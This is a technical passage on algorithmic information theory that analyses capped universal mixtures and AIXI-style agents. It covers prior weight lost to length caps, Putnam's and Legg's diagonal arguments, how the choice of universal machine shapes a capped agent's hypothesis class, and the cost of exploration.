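Their construction shows where the exponential comes from. It starts with a deterministic source and a prefix of its output that has probability q under the mixture, with q close to $2^{-K}$. It then changes the predictor to treat the next N bits after this prefix as fair coin tosses. Each changed prediction adds at most one bit of divergence, but only with probability q, so the total is at most qN. An allowance of η therefore permits η/q changed predictions. On the source in question, the prefix always occurs, and every changed prediction has a squared error of one half. With η = 0.001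 and $q=2^{-20}$, the predictor can make 1,048 such predictions, with a total error of 524. With $q=2^{-30}$, the error is more than half a million. Averaged over the prior, the excess is still below 0.0007.

A truncated mixture may not satisfy Li and Teng's condition. If it gives probability zero to a string that is possible under ξ, its divergence is infinite, so it needs a fallback such as a fair coin. Even with a fallback, no finite η bounds the divergence for data of every length. A capped mixture with a time cap is computable, so Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence on which the mixture never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. The universal mixture gives this sequence positive weight, so the divergence between the two predictors grows without limit as the data gets longer. A designer should therefore fix the data length n and use an η for that length.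 The average-case result holds separately for each n.

There is a simple way to estimate this η. Scale the prior weights so that they sum to one, and suppose the cap removes a share R of them. If the fair coin receives exactly this share, then

$$\eta\le R\,n$$

because the coin costs at most one extra bit per bit of data, and only on the fraction R of occasions when an excluded model is the source. For R = 0.001 and n = 100, η is at most 0.1 and the average excess error at most 0.07.

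In this scheme, the models under the cap keep their full weights, so their guarantees still hold and any severe loss occurs on sources above the cap. If the designer knows of an important source that is too long, the best remedy is to add it by hand. If its model gets 1% of the total weight, the predictor's total error on that source is at most ln 100, or about 4.6, regardless of the model's length.

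### How much prior weight a cap removes

R does not necessarily fall by half with each extra bit of l, because the number of programs grows with length even as each program's weight halves. For example, suppose a routine reads the number 1,000, copies the next 1,000 bits to its output and halts. If the routine takes 8 bits and the number about 20, there are $2^{1000}$ such programs, each about 1,028 bits long. Their combined weight is about $2^{-28}$, and a cap of 1,000 bits removes all of it.

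No computable function g(l) that tends to zero can be an upper bound on the weight of the halting programs longer than l bits. Suppose g were such a bound. For each k, we could compute the first length $l_k$ at which $g(l_k)\le 2^{-k}$. A short routine could then read k, compute $l_k$, copy that many further bits and halt. These programs are all longer than $l_k$. If the routine takes c bits and k takes about $2\log_2 k$ bits, their combined weight is about $2^{-c}/k^2$. For large k, this is greater than $2^{-k}$, which contradicts the assumption. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Solovay Functions* (2009) contains the closely related result that if f is computable and the sum of $2^{-f(n)}$ is finite, then K(n) is at most f(n) plus a constant. So, up to a constant factor, the weights $2^{-K(n)}$ shrink no faster than the terms of any computable series with a finite sum.

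The weight at length N tends to zero as N grows. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* proves this for prefix-free universal machines, where that weight equals the share of N-bit strings that are halting programs. The weight need not fall smoothly, though. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* notes that a universal machine can be chosen to have no halting programs of odd length. On such a machine, raising the cap from 20 to 21 bits adds no weight, so seeing no change after a small increase in the cap is poor evidence that little weight remains above it.

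A designer who uses a restricted language instead of a universal machine may be able to calculate R exactly. If every code is a valid model and the weights sum to one, R is one minus the total weight of the models under the cap.

Much of the removed weight also makes little difference to predictions. Many long programs only repeat short ones, for example by adding a comment that the machine skips. *Properties of optimal prefix-free machines as instantaneous codes* (2010) shows that $2^{-K(s)}$ is a universal probability. Therefore, all the programs for a string s together have at most a constant times the weight of the shortest one. If the shortest program fits under the cap, removing the others reduces the weight of s by at most that constant factor, and the limit of ℓ ln 2 does not change, because its proof uses only one program. The $2^{1000}$ copying programs print different strings,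 but one short fair-coin model makes the same predictions as all of them together.

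## Which sequences a cap puts out of reach

Some sources above the cap do little harm, because a short model predicts them almost as well as the exact one would. The sequences that Putnam's diagonal argument builds against a given computable predictor are at the other extreme. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) works out how complex such sequences are, which shows what a capped predictor has to miss.

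### The sequence that contradicts its predictor

Take any computable predictor p that names the next bit. Run it on no data and write down the opposite of its prediction. Then run it on that one bit, write down the opposite again, and so on:

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 \ldots x_n)$$

For example, suppose the predictor predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so the first bit is a 1. It then predicts 1, so the second bit is a 0, which makes a tie, and the cycle repeats. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence, 101010…. A designer could add a rule that continues any alternating pattern. The improved predictor learns 101010…, but its own defeating sequence begins 1100101010.

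A program for the defeating sequence needs only the predictor's program and a few fixed instructions that run it and flip its answers. If those instructions take c bits, then

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

where ω is the defeating sequence. With c = 30, a 500-bit predictor fails completely on some sequence that a 530-bit program can print.

The version for predictors that give probabilities must allow for approximation error, because a computer cannot always tell whether a number it can only approximate is above or below one half. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, therefore computes the predictor's probability of a 1 only to within one sixth, then chooses the bit that this estimate makes less likely. The predictor gives the wrong bit a probability of at least one third at every step, so its errors add up to at least N/3 after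 N bits. A finer approximation brings the guaranteed error per bit as close to one half as desired. A predictor made for this sequence makes no errors.

### What the argument rules out

Putnam aimed his argument at the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reads the argument as a conflict between two reasonable demands. A universal method should eventually pick up every computable pattern and should itself be computable, but no method can do both.

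Putnam believed that scientists can escape this limit by accepting the first hypothesis that fits the data from among those that people have actually proposed. If someone eventually proposes the true hypothesis, this method will find it. Sterkenburg objects that the method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and no program can produce a supply that contains all the computable ones and nothing else. A Bayesian mixture with the same supply would do just as well. For any computable sequence, some computable version of each method learns it, but no single version learns them all. A capped mixture is one such version, and its caps help determine which sequences it can learn.

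Solomonoff's universal mixture meets the first demand but not the second. Sterkenburg's article uses another diagonal construction to show that a universal predictor cannot have even a weaker kind of computability, in which a program produces estimates of each prediction that only ever rise towards the true value. The construction adds 1s to a sequence until the estimated probability of the next 1 exceeds one half, then adds a 0 and starts again. If such estimates existed, this sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would keep failing to predict its 0s. In practice, someone has to decide when to stop refining an estimate and use it. As Sterkenburg points out in his later chapter, if a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which cannot be universal.

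Carnap did not think a good method had to learn every computable pattern. Putnam's example was a law that objects in prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider it. He preferred laws in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols before it. A designer can likewise accept that the agent will not learn some patterns. Something like the defeating sequence can arise in a world that contains a copy of the agent, though the sequence looks contrived.

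### How much a capped predictor has to contain

Legg says that a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, with no limit on data or computing time. By this standard, a computable predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, but it needs to be given the number h of programs of at most n bits that print forever.

To predict bit k + 1, Legg's predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits. It then picks the first of these, in a fixed order, that agrees with the data so far, and uses that program's next bit as its prediction. The single number h replaces the table of stuck programs that a predictor with a fixed cap would otherwise need.

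Suppose there are five programs. Three print forever, one gets stuck after seven bits and one never prints anything, so h = 3. During the first seven bits, the program that later gets stuck may be among the first three to finish, and the predictor may leave out the correct program. From the eighth bit on, only the three endless programs can print enough bits, so the predictor always waits for exactly those three. If it used h = 4 instead, it would wait forever at the eighth bit. If it used h = 2, it might leave out the slowest program at every step, even if that program is the correct one.

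The number of early mistakes is finite but can be very large, since a short program may print a very long string before it stops printing. A predictor given in advance the set of programs that print forever could take a weighted vote among them and make at most n mistakes.

Since h is less than $2^{n+1}$, Legg can encode it in about

$$n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$$

bits. This is 30 bits for n = 20 and 1,021 for n = 1,000, and the rest of the predictor adds a constant.

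Legg also proves that no much shorter predictor can do the same job. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn its own defeating sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c, and therefore

$$K(p) > n - c$$

The predictor has to be about 1,000 bits long, even though "average over all programs of up to 1,000 bits" is a short instruction. The instruction defines the predictions but doesn't give a way to compute them. Computing them also requires knowing which programs get stuck, and that information takes up nearly all of the predictor's length.

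The theorem may have no practical content when the cap is very small. If c is 30 and n is 20, it implies only that the predictor is longer than −10 bits.

### Complex sequences that are easy to learn

A high complexity does not by itself make a sequence hard to predict. Legg defines a different measure, which we can call predictor complexity. It is the length of the shortest program that learns to predict a sequence, as opposed to generating it:

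$$\dot K(\omega) = \min\{\ell(p) : p \text{ learns to predict } \omega\}$$

Predictor complexity is never more than a constant above ordinary complexity, because a predictor can run the program that generates the sequence and read off the next bit. It can also be far lower. For example, a program that prints 1,000 coin tosses followed by zeros forever typically needs about 1,000 bits, but a much shorter predictor that always names 0 makes about 500 mistakes on the tosses and none afterwards.

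A block of 1,000 coin tosses repeated forever is similar. A short predictor can look for the simplest repeating pattern that fits the data and continue it. It can be short because it gets the block from the data instead of storing it in its program. The complicated part of this sequence never ends, and Legg notes that deleting any number of complete blocks from the start leaves a sequence about as complex as before.

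Whether a capped mixture benefits from this depends on what the cap applies to. Under a 20-bit cap on deterministic programs, the first 40 bits of the random block will almost certainly rule out every program. A mixture of capped probability models can do better. One such model picks a block length b with probability 1/(b(b+1)), tosses b fair coins and repeats the result forever. It encodes our sequence in about 1,020 bits in total, 1,000 for the tosses and 20 for the block length. If the model is ℓ bits long and fits under the cap, the mixture needs at most ℓ more bits, however long the data continue. Almost all of these bits go to the first block, which nobody could have predicted without knowing it in advance.

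### Sequences that defeat every short predictor

For every n, Legg constructs a single computable sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although the sequence's complexity is only n + O(log n).

The construction uses a master predictor that copies whichever short predictor has made the fewest mistakes so far, and it makes each bit of the sequence the opposite of the master's prediction. Suppose there are three short predictors: one that always predicts 0, one that always predicts 1, and one that predicts 0 first and then repeats the last bit. If the master breaks ties in that order, the sequence is 101010…. The first two predictors are each wrong half the time, and the third is wrong every time.

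In general, the followed predictor has made the fewest mistakes and has just made another. Because there are finitely many predictors, every predictor's total number of mistakes must grow without limit. The master must also identify which short programs are valid predictors, meaning that they produce an output for every possible input. A count of the valid predictors is again enough, and encoding it takes most of the n + O(log n) bits. Legg concludes that a predictor for such a sequence needs special information that it cannot learn by observing the sequence.

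| Sequence | Complexity | Predictor complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 010101… | Low | Low |
| 1,000 coin tosses, then zeros | About 1,000 bits | Low |
| A block of 1,000 coin tosses, repeated | About 1,000 bits | Low |
| Legg's sequence for n = 1,000 | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits |

The last three sequences all need programs longer than a 100-bit cap allows, but only the last one has no short predictor.

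A predictor fails Legg's standard even if it makes only one mistake in every billion bits. When the list of predictors is very long, the construction guarantees only rare mistakes by each one. Leshem proves a much stronger failure for primitive-recursive predictors, which are programs that always finish because every loop has a limit on its repetitions, set before it starts. Leshem builds the sequence in blocks of $k^3$ bits and chooses each block so that the first $k$ predictors on a list each get half of it wrong, give or take $k^2$ bits. Such a block exists because most random blocks of that length would work. For $k = 100$, each of the first 100 predictors makes between 490,000 and 510,000 mistakes in a million bits. In the long run, every primitive-recursive predictor is wrong half the time.

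The same method works for the predictors shorter than n bits if we know how many there are. There are therefore sequences of complexity n + O(log n) that none of them predicts better than chance.

### One cap or two

A capped predictor is a program, so it cannot learn any sequence whose predictor complexity is greater than the program's length. That length depends heavily on whether there is also a time cap. The following comparison is derived from Legg's lemma on defeating sequences and is not a theorem in his paper.

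Suppose first that the only limit is a length cap of 1,000 bits, and that the predictor contains the correct value of h. The predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits, so the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than that. The predictor takes about 1,021 bits plus a constant to describe, and the defeating sequence takes only a constant more, so its complexity is just above the cap.

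With an added time cap of $2^{40}$ steps per bit, the predictor takes a weighted vote among all programs of up to 1,000 bits and drops any that exceed the time limit. It no longer needs h to determine which programs to drop. Its program consists of some fixed code and the two caps. With the encoding that Legg uses for whole numbers, l = 1,000 takes about 18 bits, and the exponent 40 takes about 12. If the fixed code takes 300 bits, including the instructions that flip the answers, the sequence that defeats the predictor has a program of only about 330 bits.

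The sequence has a 330-bit program, far below the 1,000-bit length cap, yet the predictor never learns it. If a program of up to 1,000 bits could print the sequence within the time limit, the predictor would make at most 1,000 mistakes, but it gets every bit wrong. So the sequence is excluded only because all its short programs run too slowly. The 330-bit program may have to simulate up to $2^{1000}$ other programs for $2^{40}$ steps each before printing a single bit.

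A predictor with caps on both program length and running time therefore does not learn every sequence that has a program shorter than l bits. Raising the length cap alone barely changes this. With l = 10,000 and the same time cap, the program for the defeating sequence is only about four bits longer, because only the number l changes, but it takes longer to run. Under a 20-bit cap, the program's fixed code alone would probably exceed the limit, and the program might then be both too long and too slow.

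The same trade-off appears with softer time limits. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies a mixture that divides each program's weight by its running time. On any sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length), a predictor using this mixture makes a number of mistakes that grows at most logarithmically. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, so would the program for its defeating sequence, and getting every bit of that sequence wrong would contradict the logarithmic bound. Filan and colleagues prove that the mixture is not computable in polynomial time, and give a doubly exponential upper bound on the time it needs.

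Legg's lower bound also holds for complexity measures that count time, as long as flipping a bit adds little to the measured complexity. A short program can predict a large class of sequences, but only slowly.

### What no proof can certify

Legg's last theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms that can express the statement "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n". Beyond some value of n, the axioms cannot prove this statement for any predictor, even though it is true of infinitely many predictors.

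The proof resembles Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A program can go through all possible proofs in order until it finds one of a statement of this kind for a given n, and then output the predictor p. The program contains the axioms, code for checking proofs and n. If the axioms and code take 900 bits and n takes about 18, then p has a description of 918 bits. But a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity n needs more than n − c bits. For n above 918 + c, finding a proof would therefore lead to a contradiction, so the search can never succeed.

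Legg puts the threshold "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices of axioms and machine. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) repeats this figure. Neither paper gives a calculation for it, so a designer should treat it as a rough estimate.

The theorem also limits what anyone can prove about the advice h. Proving that some number is the right value of h for n = 2,000 would also prove that Legg's predictor works at that size. If the threshold is near 1,000, no such proof exists. A designer could have the right number by luck, but could not confirm it by testing, because a program that has printed a trillion bits may never print the next one.

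A 20-bit cap is well below the threshold, so the theorem does not apply to it. A proof can still be hard to find, as shown by the work needed to settle which programs of up to 84 bits halt on one machine.

The theorem also doesn't rule out guarantees that include a time limit. The halving argument still proves that a predictor with caps on both program length and running time makes at most l mistakes, because the proof doesn't depend on knowing which programs get stuck.

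Legg and colleagues conclude that there is "no hope" for a practical algorithm that can learn any computable data. They are right if "any" includes sequences that no physical computer could produce. But Legg shows that sequences of high predictor complexity take extremely long to compute, so the theorem implies much less about data from sources that run at a realistic speed.

Leshem's predictor shows how much a designer can still prove. It averages over a list of all primitive-recursive predictors, adding number e to the average after e(e+1)/2 bits and reducing each one's weight as its errors accumulate. The predictor itself is computable but not primitive-recursive, since otherwise its defeating sequence would be one that it has to learn. After N bits, its total error exceeds that of predictor number e by at most

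$$\frac{e(e+1)}{2} + \sqrt{N}\left[\ln\big((e+1)(e+2)\big) + 0.43\right]$$

For e = 100 and a million bits, this is about 14,700, or 1.5 errors per hundred bits. The guarantee is much weaker for predictors far down the list. If the list is in order of length, a 20-bit predictor may be number one million and join the average only after about 500 billion bits. But the proof works for any order that a program can produce, so the designer can put the predictors that matter most first.

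## How the universal machine decides what fits under the cap

A designer who orders Leshem's list can put the most important predictors first. The designer of a capped agent has similar influence through the choice of universal machine, which determines the length of every program. Without a cap, a poor choice causes a predictor to make only a bounded number of extra errors, but it can leave a capped agent unable to learn an environment because every program for that environment is longer than the cap.

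### The invariance theorem with and without a cap

Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can imitate any machine, some program of c bits makes it imitate V. Putting these c bits in front of a program for V gives a program for U with the same output, so

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c$$

for every object x. This is the invariance theorem, and c is the compiler constant. As Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, recount, Solomonoff had already proved essentially this result in 1964 and called the added bits "translation instructions". Imitating U on V takes a different program, whose length we can call c′.

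The constant does little harm to an uncapped predictor. If c is 30, choosing U over V raises the limit on a weighted vote's mistakes by at most 30, however long the sequence is.

Now write C_U(l) for the set of environments that have a program of at most l bits on U. The theorem gives

$$C_V(l-c)\;\subseteq\; C_U(l)\;\subseteq\; C_V(l+c')$$

Everything that fits within l − c bits on V fits within l bits on U. If c is at least l, this guarantees nothing. Even a small constant matters when the cap is small. With l = 20 and c = 10, the guarantee covers only V's programs of up to ten bits. There are at most 1,024 of these, while V can have more than a million programs of up to 20 bits.

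### How long real interpreters are

Bauwens and colleagues quote Andrei Kolmogorov's guess that complexity estimates from reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Kolmogorov thought this difference was small enough to make the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined in practice, but it is far too large for a 20-bit cap.

Measured sizes agree with the guess. Binary lambda calculus is a very small programming language in which every program is a function, written in bits. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives a 232-bit interpreter for the language, written in the language itself. An interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with eight commands, takes 829 bits. Gregory Chaitin built a universal machine on a version of the language LISP, and *The Limits of Mathematics* works out some of its constants. Describing two objects together takes at most 56 bits more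 than describing each separately, and one general bound on the complexity of a string includes a constant of 441 bits. These figures are upper limits, because someone may find a shorter program.

With c = 829, a 1,000-bit cap guarantees room only for programs that take up to 171 bits in the other language. A 10,000-bit cap guarantees room for those of up to 9,171 bits, so the choice of machine matters less as the cap grows.

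Interpreters also take time. IOCCC's *2012/tromp* (2012), Tromp's entry in a contest for obscure C programs, reports how long a 167-bit program takes to print the first 210 bits of a sequence that marks the prime numbers. It takes 0.04 seconds directly, 0.19 seconds through one layer of self-interpretation, 1.9 seconds through two, 23.5 seconds through three and nearly five minutes through four. After the first layer, each additional 232-bit layer multiplies the running time by 10 or more. If the agent also has a time cap, the guarantee holds only for programs that are c bits shorter than the length cap and several times faster than the time cap requires.

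### Hiding the ordinary programs, or favouring one environment

For any given cap, one can build a universal machine on which every program under the cap runs a trivial environment, meaning one that returns the same observation and reward in every cycle whatever the agent does. For example, let U start by reading the zeros at the beginning of its program. If it reads 21 zeros, it runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine V. If it reads a 1 before then, it stops reading and runs a trivial environment, whose observation and reward are determined by the number of zeros read.

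U is universal because it can run every program of V with 21 extra bits, and an uncapped predictor makes at most 21 more mistakes with U than with V. Under a 20-bit cap, however, the class contains exactly 20 programs, from 1 to the string of 19 zeros and a 1, and all of them are trivial. The designer would need a 41-bit cap on U to get back what a 20-bit cap admits on V.

This problem can't be detected from the share of prior weight that the cap removes. The 20 trivial programs have a total weight of $1-2^{-20}$, so the cap removes less than a millionth. The average-case guarantee still holds, but it averages over U's prior, under which the environment is almost certainly trivial.

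Ordinary textbook machines use the same method. Bauwens and colleagues describe one by André Nies that reads e − 1 zeros and a 1, then runs machine number e from a list. Under a 20-bit cap, only the first 20 machines on the list can run, and the twentieth has no bits left for input. Which programs fit under the cap therefore depends on the order of the list.

A stricter definition of universality would not exclude such machines. Some authors require only that a machine's complexities be minimal up to a constant, while others require that it imitate every machine, using a fixed prefix for each. Bauwens and colleagues prove that both definitions allow exactly the same complexity functions. Strings that start with enough zeros are never the shortest program for anything, so one can make the machine run a fully universal machine on whatever follows those zeros without changing any complexity.

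The opposite trick gives a chosen environment a one-bit program. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, combines the two tricks. His target was Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments with weights $2^{-K}$. On his machine, the program 1 runs the chosen environment. A program that starts with one to n zeros and then a 1 never halts, and one that starts with n + 1 zeros runs the rest of its bits on an ordinary machine. The chosen environment therefore has weight 1/2, and all the others together have at most $2^{-n}$. The agent's score is half its reward in the chosen environment, plus a remainder that becomes arbitrarily small as n grows.

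The chosen environment may be a video game that takes a million bits to describe on any ordinary machine. The cap does not count those bits, because they are now part of the machine's definition. This can be a useful way to add an important environment by hand, but it leaves less room for the others. If n = 10 and l = 20, ordinary programs now fit only if they are at most nine bits long.

### The indifference prior

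A badly chosen machine can do more damage to an agent than to a predictor. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs two such machines, one of which makes every policy equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles.

Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads m bits, called a mask, and then an ordinary environment program p. In each cycle, it sends p the agent's action if the corresponding mask bit is 0, and the other action if the bit is 1. All masks have the same length, so all $2^m$ versions of p have the same weight.

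For example, let p give a reward of 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0, and let m be 2. The table shows the two rewards the agent gets under each mask if it takes action 1 twice, or action 0 and then action 1.

| Mask | Rewards for actions 1, 1 | Rewards for actions 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 01 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 11 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both columns contain each pair of rewards once, so the two plans have the same expected reward. Experience does not help, because the first reward reveals only the first bit of the mask, and the second reward is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same holds for every p and every plan, so the agent's actions depend only on its rule for breaking ties.

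The construction needs a finite lifetime known in advance. The mask has no effect after cycle m, so the actions of an agent that lives longer than that matter again. Leike and Hutter consider the machine unnatural for this reason, and because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

Capping program length at l bits does not break the tie between actions. If l is at most m, the lifetime in cycles, the class is empty, so all actions tie. If l is greater than m, the class contains every ordinary program of up to l − m bits with all its masks, and the tie is still exact. For example, with a lifetime of ten cycles and a 20-bit cap, the class contains every ordinary program of up to ten bits in 1,024 versions, one for each mask.

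### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's second machine makes AIXI follow any computable policy π the machine's designer chooses. It doesn't require the agent to have a finite lifetime or a length cap. The machine gives most of the weight to environments that behave normally while the agent follows π but give no reward once it departs from π.

We can define the machine like the earlier ones. If a program starts with a 1, the machine runs the rest as an ordinary environment but adds this penalty for leaving π. If it starts with eight zeros, the machine runs the rest without the penalty. The penalised versions then have 128 times the weight of the unpenalised ones.

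As long as the agent follows π, both versions produce the same data, so this ratio never changes. The unpenalised versions keep 1/129 of the weight. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and π has an expected average reward of 0.01. Even if some other action would earn the maximum reward forever in every unpenalised environment, its expected value is only 1/129, or about 0.008, which is less than 0.01. The agent therefore stays with π and never gets the evidence that would show there is no penalty.

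In general, if the ratio is 1 to ε, AIXI follows π whenever the expected reward of doing so is above ε. For example, if π gets only every third bit right in a prediction task, AIXI would do the same, while random guessing would get half the bits right. Leike and Hutter also show that for some universal machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy by Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI has the highest possible score only if the measure uses the same machine as AIXI.

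A cap makes the dogmatic prior worse. Under a 20-bit cap, the class includes penalised versions of ordinary programs up to 19 bits long, but unpenalised versions only of those up to 12 bits. If the real environment has a 15-bit program, the class contains it only with the penalty. Once the data have ruled out all the shorter programs, the agent's expected reward for leaving π is exactly zero. An uncapped agent may leave if π does badly enough, but the capped agent stays as long as π has any positive expected reward.

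AIXItl has a further weakness of this kind, the Gödel prior, which is aimed at the proofs that it relies on.

The trouble comes from how the agent acts as well as from its prior. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that an agent using Thompson sampling eventually does as well as the best policy. Such an agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. The result assumes that the true environment is in the agent's class, so under a cap the choice of universal machine still determines which environments the result covers.

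### Proposals for choosing the machine

The obvious remedy is to use a simple or natural machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* notes that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing how to encode other machines, and suggests that it is easier to argue for a natural encoding than for a natural machine. Stay's *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* presents several tiny universal machines, including one based on lambda calculus, but nothing in the theory ranks one above another.

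*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* describes an attempt to rank universal machines without relying on anyone's taste. The plan was to average over all universal machines, giving more weight to those that other machines can imitate with short programs. The aim was to repeat this calculation until it reached a stable set of weights in which strange machines counted for little, but Leike and Hutter report that no such set exists.

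One could also accept only machines with short compilers to and from some reference machine. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since its compiler takes m bits, but not the dogmatic prior. Running an ordinary program on the dogmatic machine takes only about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, or seven to eight for ε = 1/128. The compiler in the other direction must contain the policy π, so it is short if π is simple. As Leike and Hutter point out, the designer must still choose the reference machine.

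Hibbard's answer was to restrict the environments themselves. He first tried finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, and gave equal weight to all machines of the same size. In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2011) proves that every agent then gets the same score if no machine ever returns to an earlier state. For each such machine, there are others that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. The agent cannot tell these machines apart until it takes that action in that state. Because they all have equal weight, its past rewards don't help it predict the next one, so it cannot learn.

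Hibbard therefore proposed programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, fixed memory, and both a lower limit and an upper limit (a length cap) on program length. The lower limit stops a few very short programs from dominating the score, but it suits a test of intelligence better than an agent's prior, where it would remove the simplest explanations. Hibbard chose numerical operations because they favour environments that resemble the physical world, so the proposal still has a bias, but an explicit one.

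*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one minimal machine and put interpreters for their preferred languages in a separate store of background information. For a capped agent, the interpreter would then not count towards l, which solves the problem of long interpreters. But the contents of the store would also affect which programs fit under the cap, so they need the same scrutiny as the machine.

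Another response is to disregard whatever depends on the machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts as predictions of its theory only those that hold for every universal machine. For example, after a long enough run of 1s, every uncapped universal mixture assigns high probability to another 1. With a fixed cap, few such predictions remain, because the class for the machine with 21 zeros contains only constant environments.

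The usual defence of uncapped induction also appeals to the long run. Each universal mixture dominates every other one, so with enough data their predictions almost surely converge. Nobody can compute these mixtures, and the usual reply is that one can approximate them. This reply undermines the first defence, because the approximations need not converge. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor effectively rules out some computable sequence. Another predictor may give that sequence a positive probability, and the two can then disagree forever. Suppose a capped mixture on one machine includes a program for 010101…, while the mixture on another has only constant sequences and a fair coin. On this sequence, the first soon predicts every bit, while the second keeps giving each bit a probability of one half. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but none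 of them would learn those sequences, so the claim to learn every computable pattern would fail.

The remaining view is that the choice of machine is an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg describes this as the standard position among Bayesians, who hold that a prior expresses inductive assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others, and that nobody can justify them absolutely. Leike and Hutter likewise conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to the universal machine. This view seems the most sensible for a designer with a small cap. Enough data can outweigh the bias of an uncapped prior, at least in prediction, but no amount of data lets the agent learn an environment that the cap has excluded.

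The data can still help choose between machines. Young gives each universal machine a weight and updates the weights using the data. Under a cap, this enlarges the class. For example, a designer can run capped mixtures for four machines and give each a quarter of the weight. By dominance, the combined predictor needs at most two bits more than the best of the four to encode any data, though it takes about four times as long to run.

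### Comparing the class on two machines

A designer can find out how much the choice of machine matters by building the capped class on two machines that seem equally reasonable. Listing every program is easy with a cap of 20 bits. Binary lambda calculus has only 1,972 complete programs of at most 20 bits, not counting any data that follow them. Iota, another language Stay describes, has a single built-in function and 6,918 such programs.

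The two languages are among the simplest programming languages, yet they differ in which functions have short programs. The table gives the lengths of known programs for four functions.

| Function | Binary lambda calculus | Iota |
|---|---|---|
| Return the input | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| Return the first of two inputs | 7 bits | 7 bits |
| Apply the second input to the first | 11 bits | 61 bits |
| S: given x, y and z, apply x to z and the result to y(z) | 23 bits | 9 bits |

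On these figures, switching from binary lambda calculus to Iota under a 20-bit cap lets S fit but may exclude the function in the third row. The 61-bit program for that function comes from a mechanical translation, and a shorter one could exist. To find out whether one fits, the designer would have to examine the 6,918 Iota programs within the cap, some of which may never finish.

One can compare the environments that two universal machines fit under a cap of l bits by running every program of at most l bits on each machine, with a time cap and a fixed set of test action sequences, and recording the observations and rewards. Programs with identical records are treated as the same environment. The environments that appear on only one machine's list are those that depend on the choice of machine. Repeating the comparison with a few more bits on the second machine is also useful, because a constant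 difference in length may explain much of the mismatch.

The lists also help the designer spot the faulty machines described above. On the machine with 21 zeros, no environment responds to the agent's actions. Under the indifference prior, individual environments respond, so the designer has to add up the weighted rewards and check whether the total is the same for every action sequence. Under a dogmatic prior, many environments give no reward once the agent departs from one particular policy, and the lists contain no unpenalised versions of the longer ones.

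For a cap of several hundred bits, nobody can list every program. But for each machine, the designer can still write the shortest program they can find for every environment the agent has to handle. If that program fits under the length cap and meets any time cap, the environment is in the class. If the program is too long, a shorter one may still exist, so it is safer to add the environment by hand.

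## Acting under a cap: exploration, traps and worlds that contain the agent

An environment that fits under the cap can still take an agent a very long time to learn. A predictor sees the correct next bit even when it guesses wrong, so a weighted vote over the programs of up to $l$ bits makes at most $l$ mistakes. An agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, and in the worst case it needs about $2^l$ trials.

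### A password among a million

Suppose an agent enters a 20-bit password in each cycle. One of the 1,048,576 possible passwords earns a reward of 1, and the others earn nothing. A wrong guess rules out only that password. Whatever order the agent tries them in, there is an environment where the correct password comes last, after 1,048,575 wrong guesses. If the password is random, the agent makes about half a million wrong guesses on average. Hutter uses a similar example to show that an error bound that depends only on the environment's complexity $K$ cannot be better than about $2^K$.

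The agent predicts almost perfectly, because it expects no reward after each guess and is right until it finds the password. The first wrong guess provides about 1.4 millionths of a bit of information, because nearly every environment predicted the same outcome. The halving argument needs each mistake to remove at least half of the remaining weight, but a wrong guess here removes almost none. If the environment instead reported whether each guess was too high or too low, 21 guesses would always be enough.

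Under a strict 20-bit cap, the routine that checks the password uses up some of the bits. An eight-bit routine leaves room for 12-bit passwords, of which there are 4,096, and each bit added to the cap doubles that number. Observations can greatly shorten the search. If the agent sees a note with the first 15 bits of a 20-bit password, only 32 candidates remain. Hutter makes the general point that once the agent's observations contain most of the information about the environment, the exponential bound applies only to the part still unknown.

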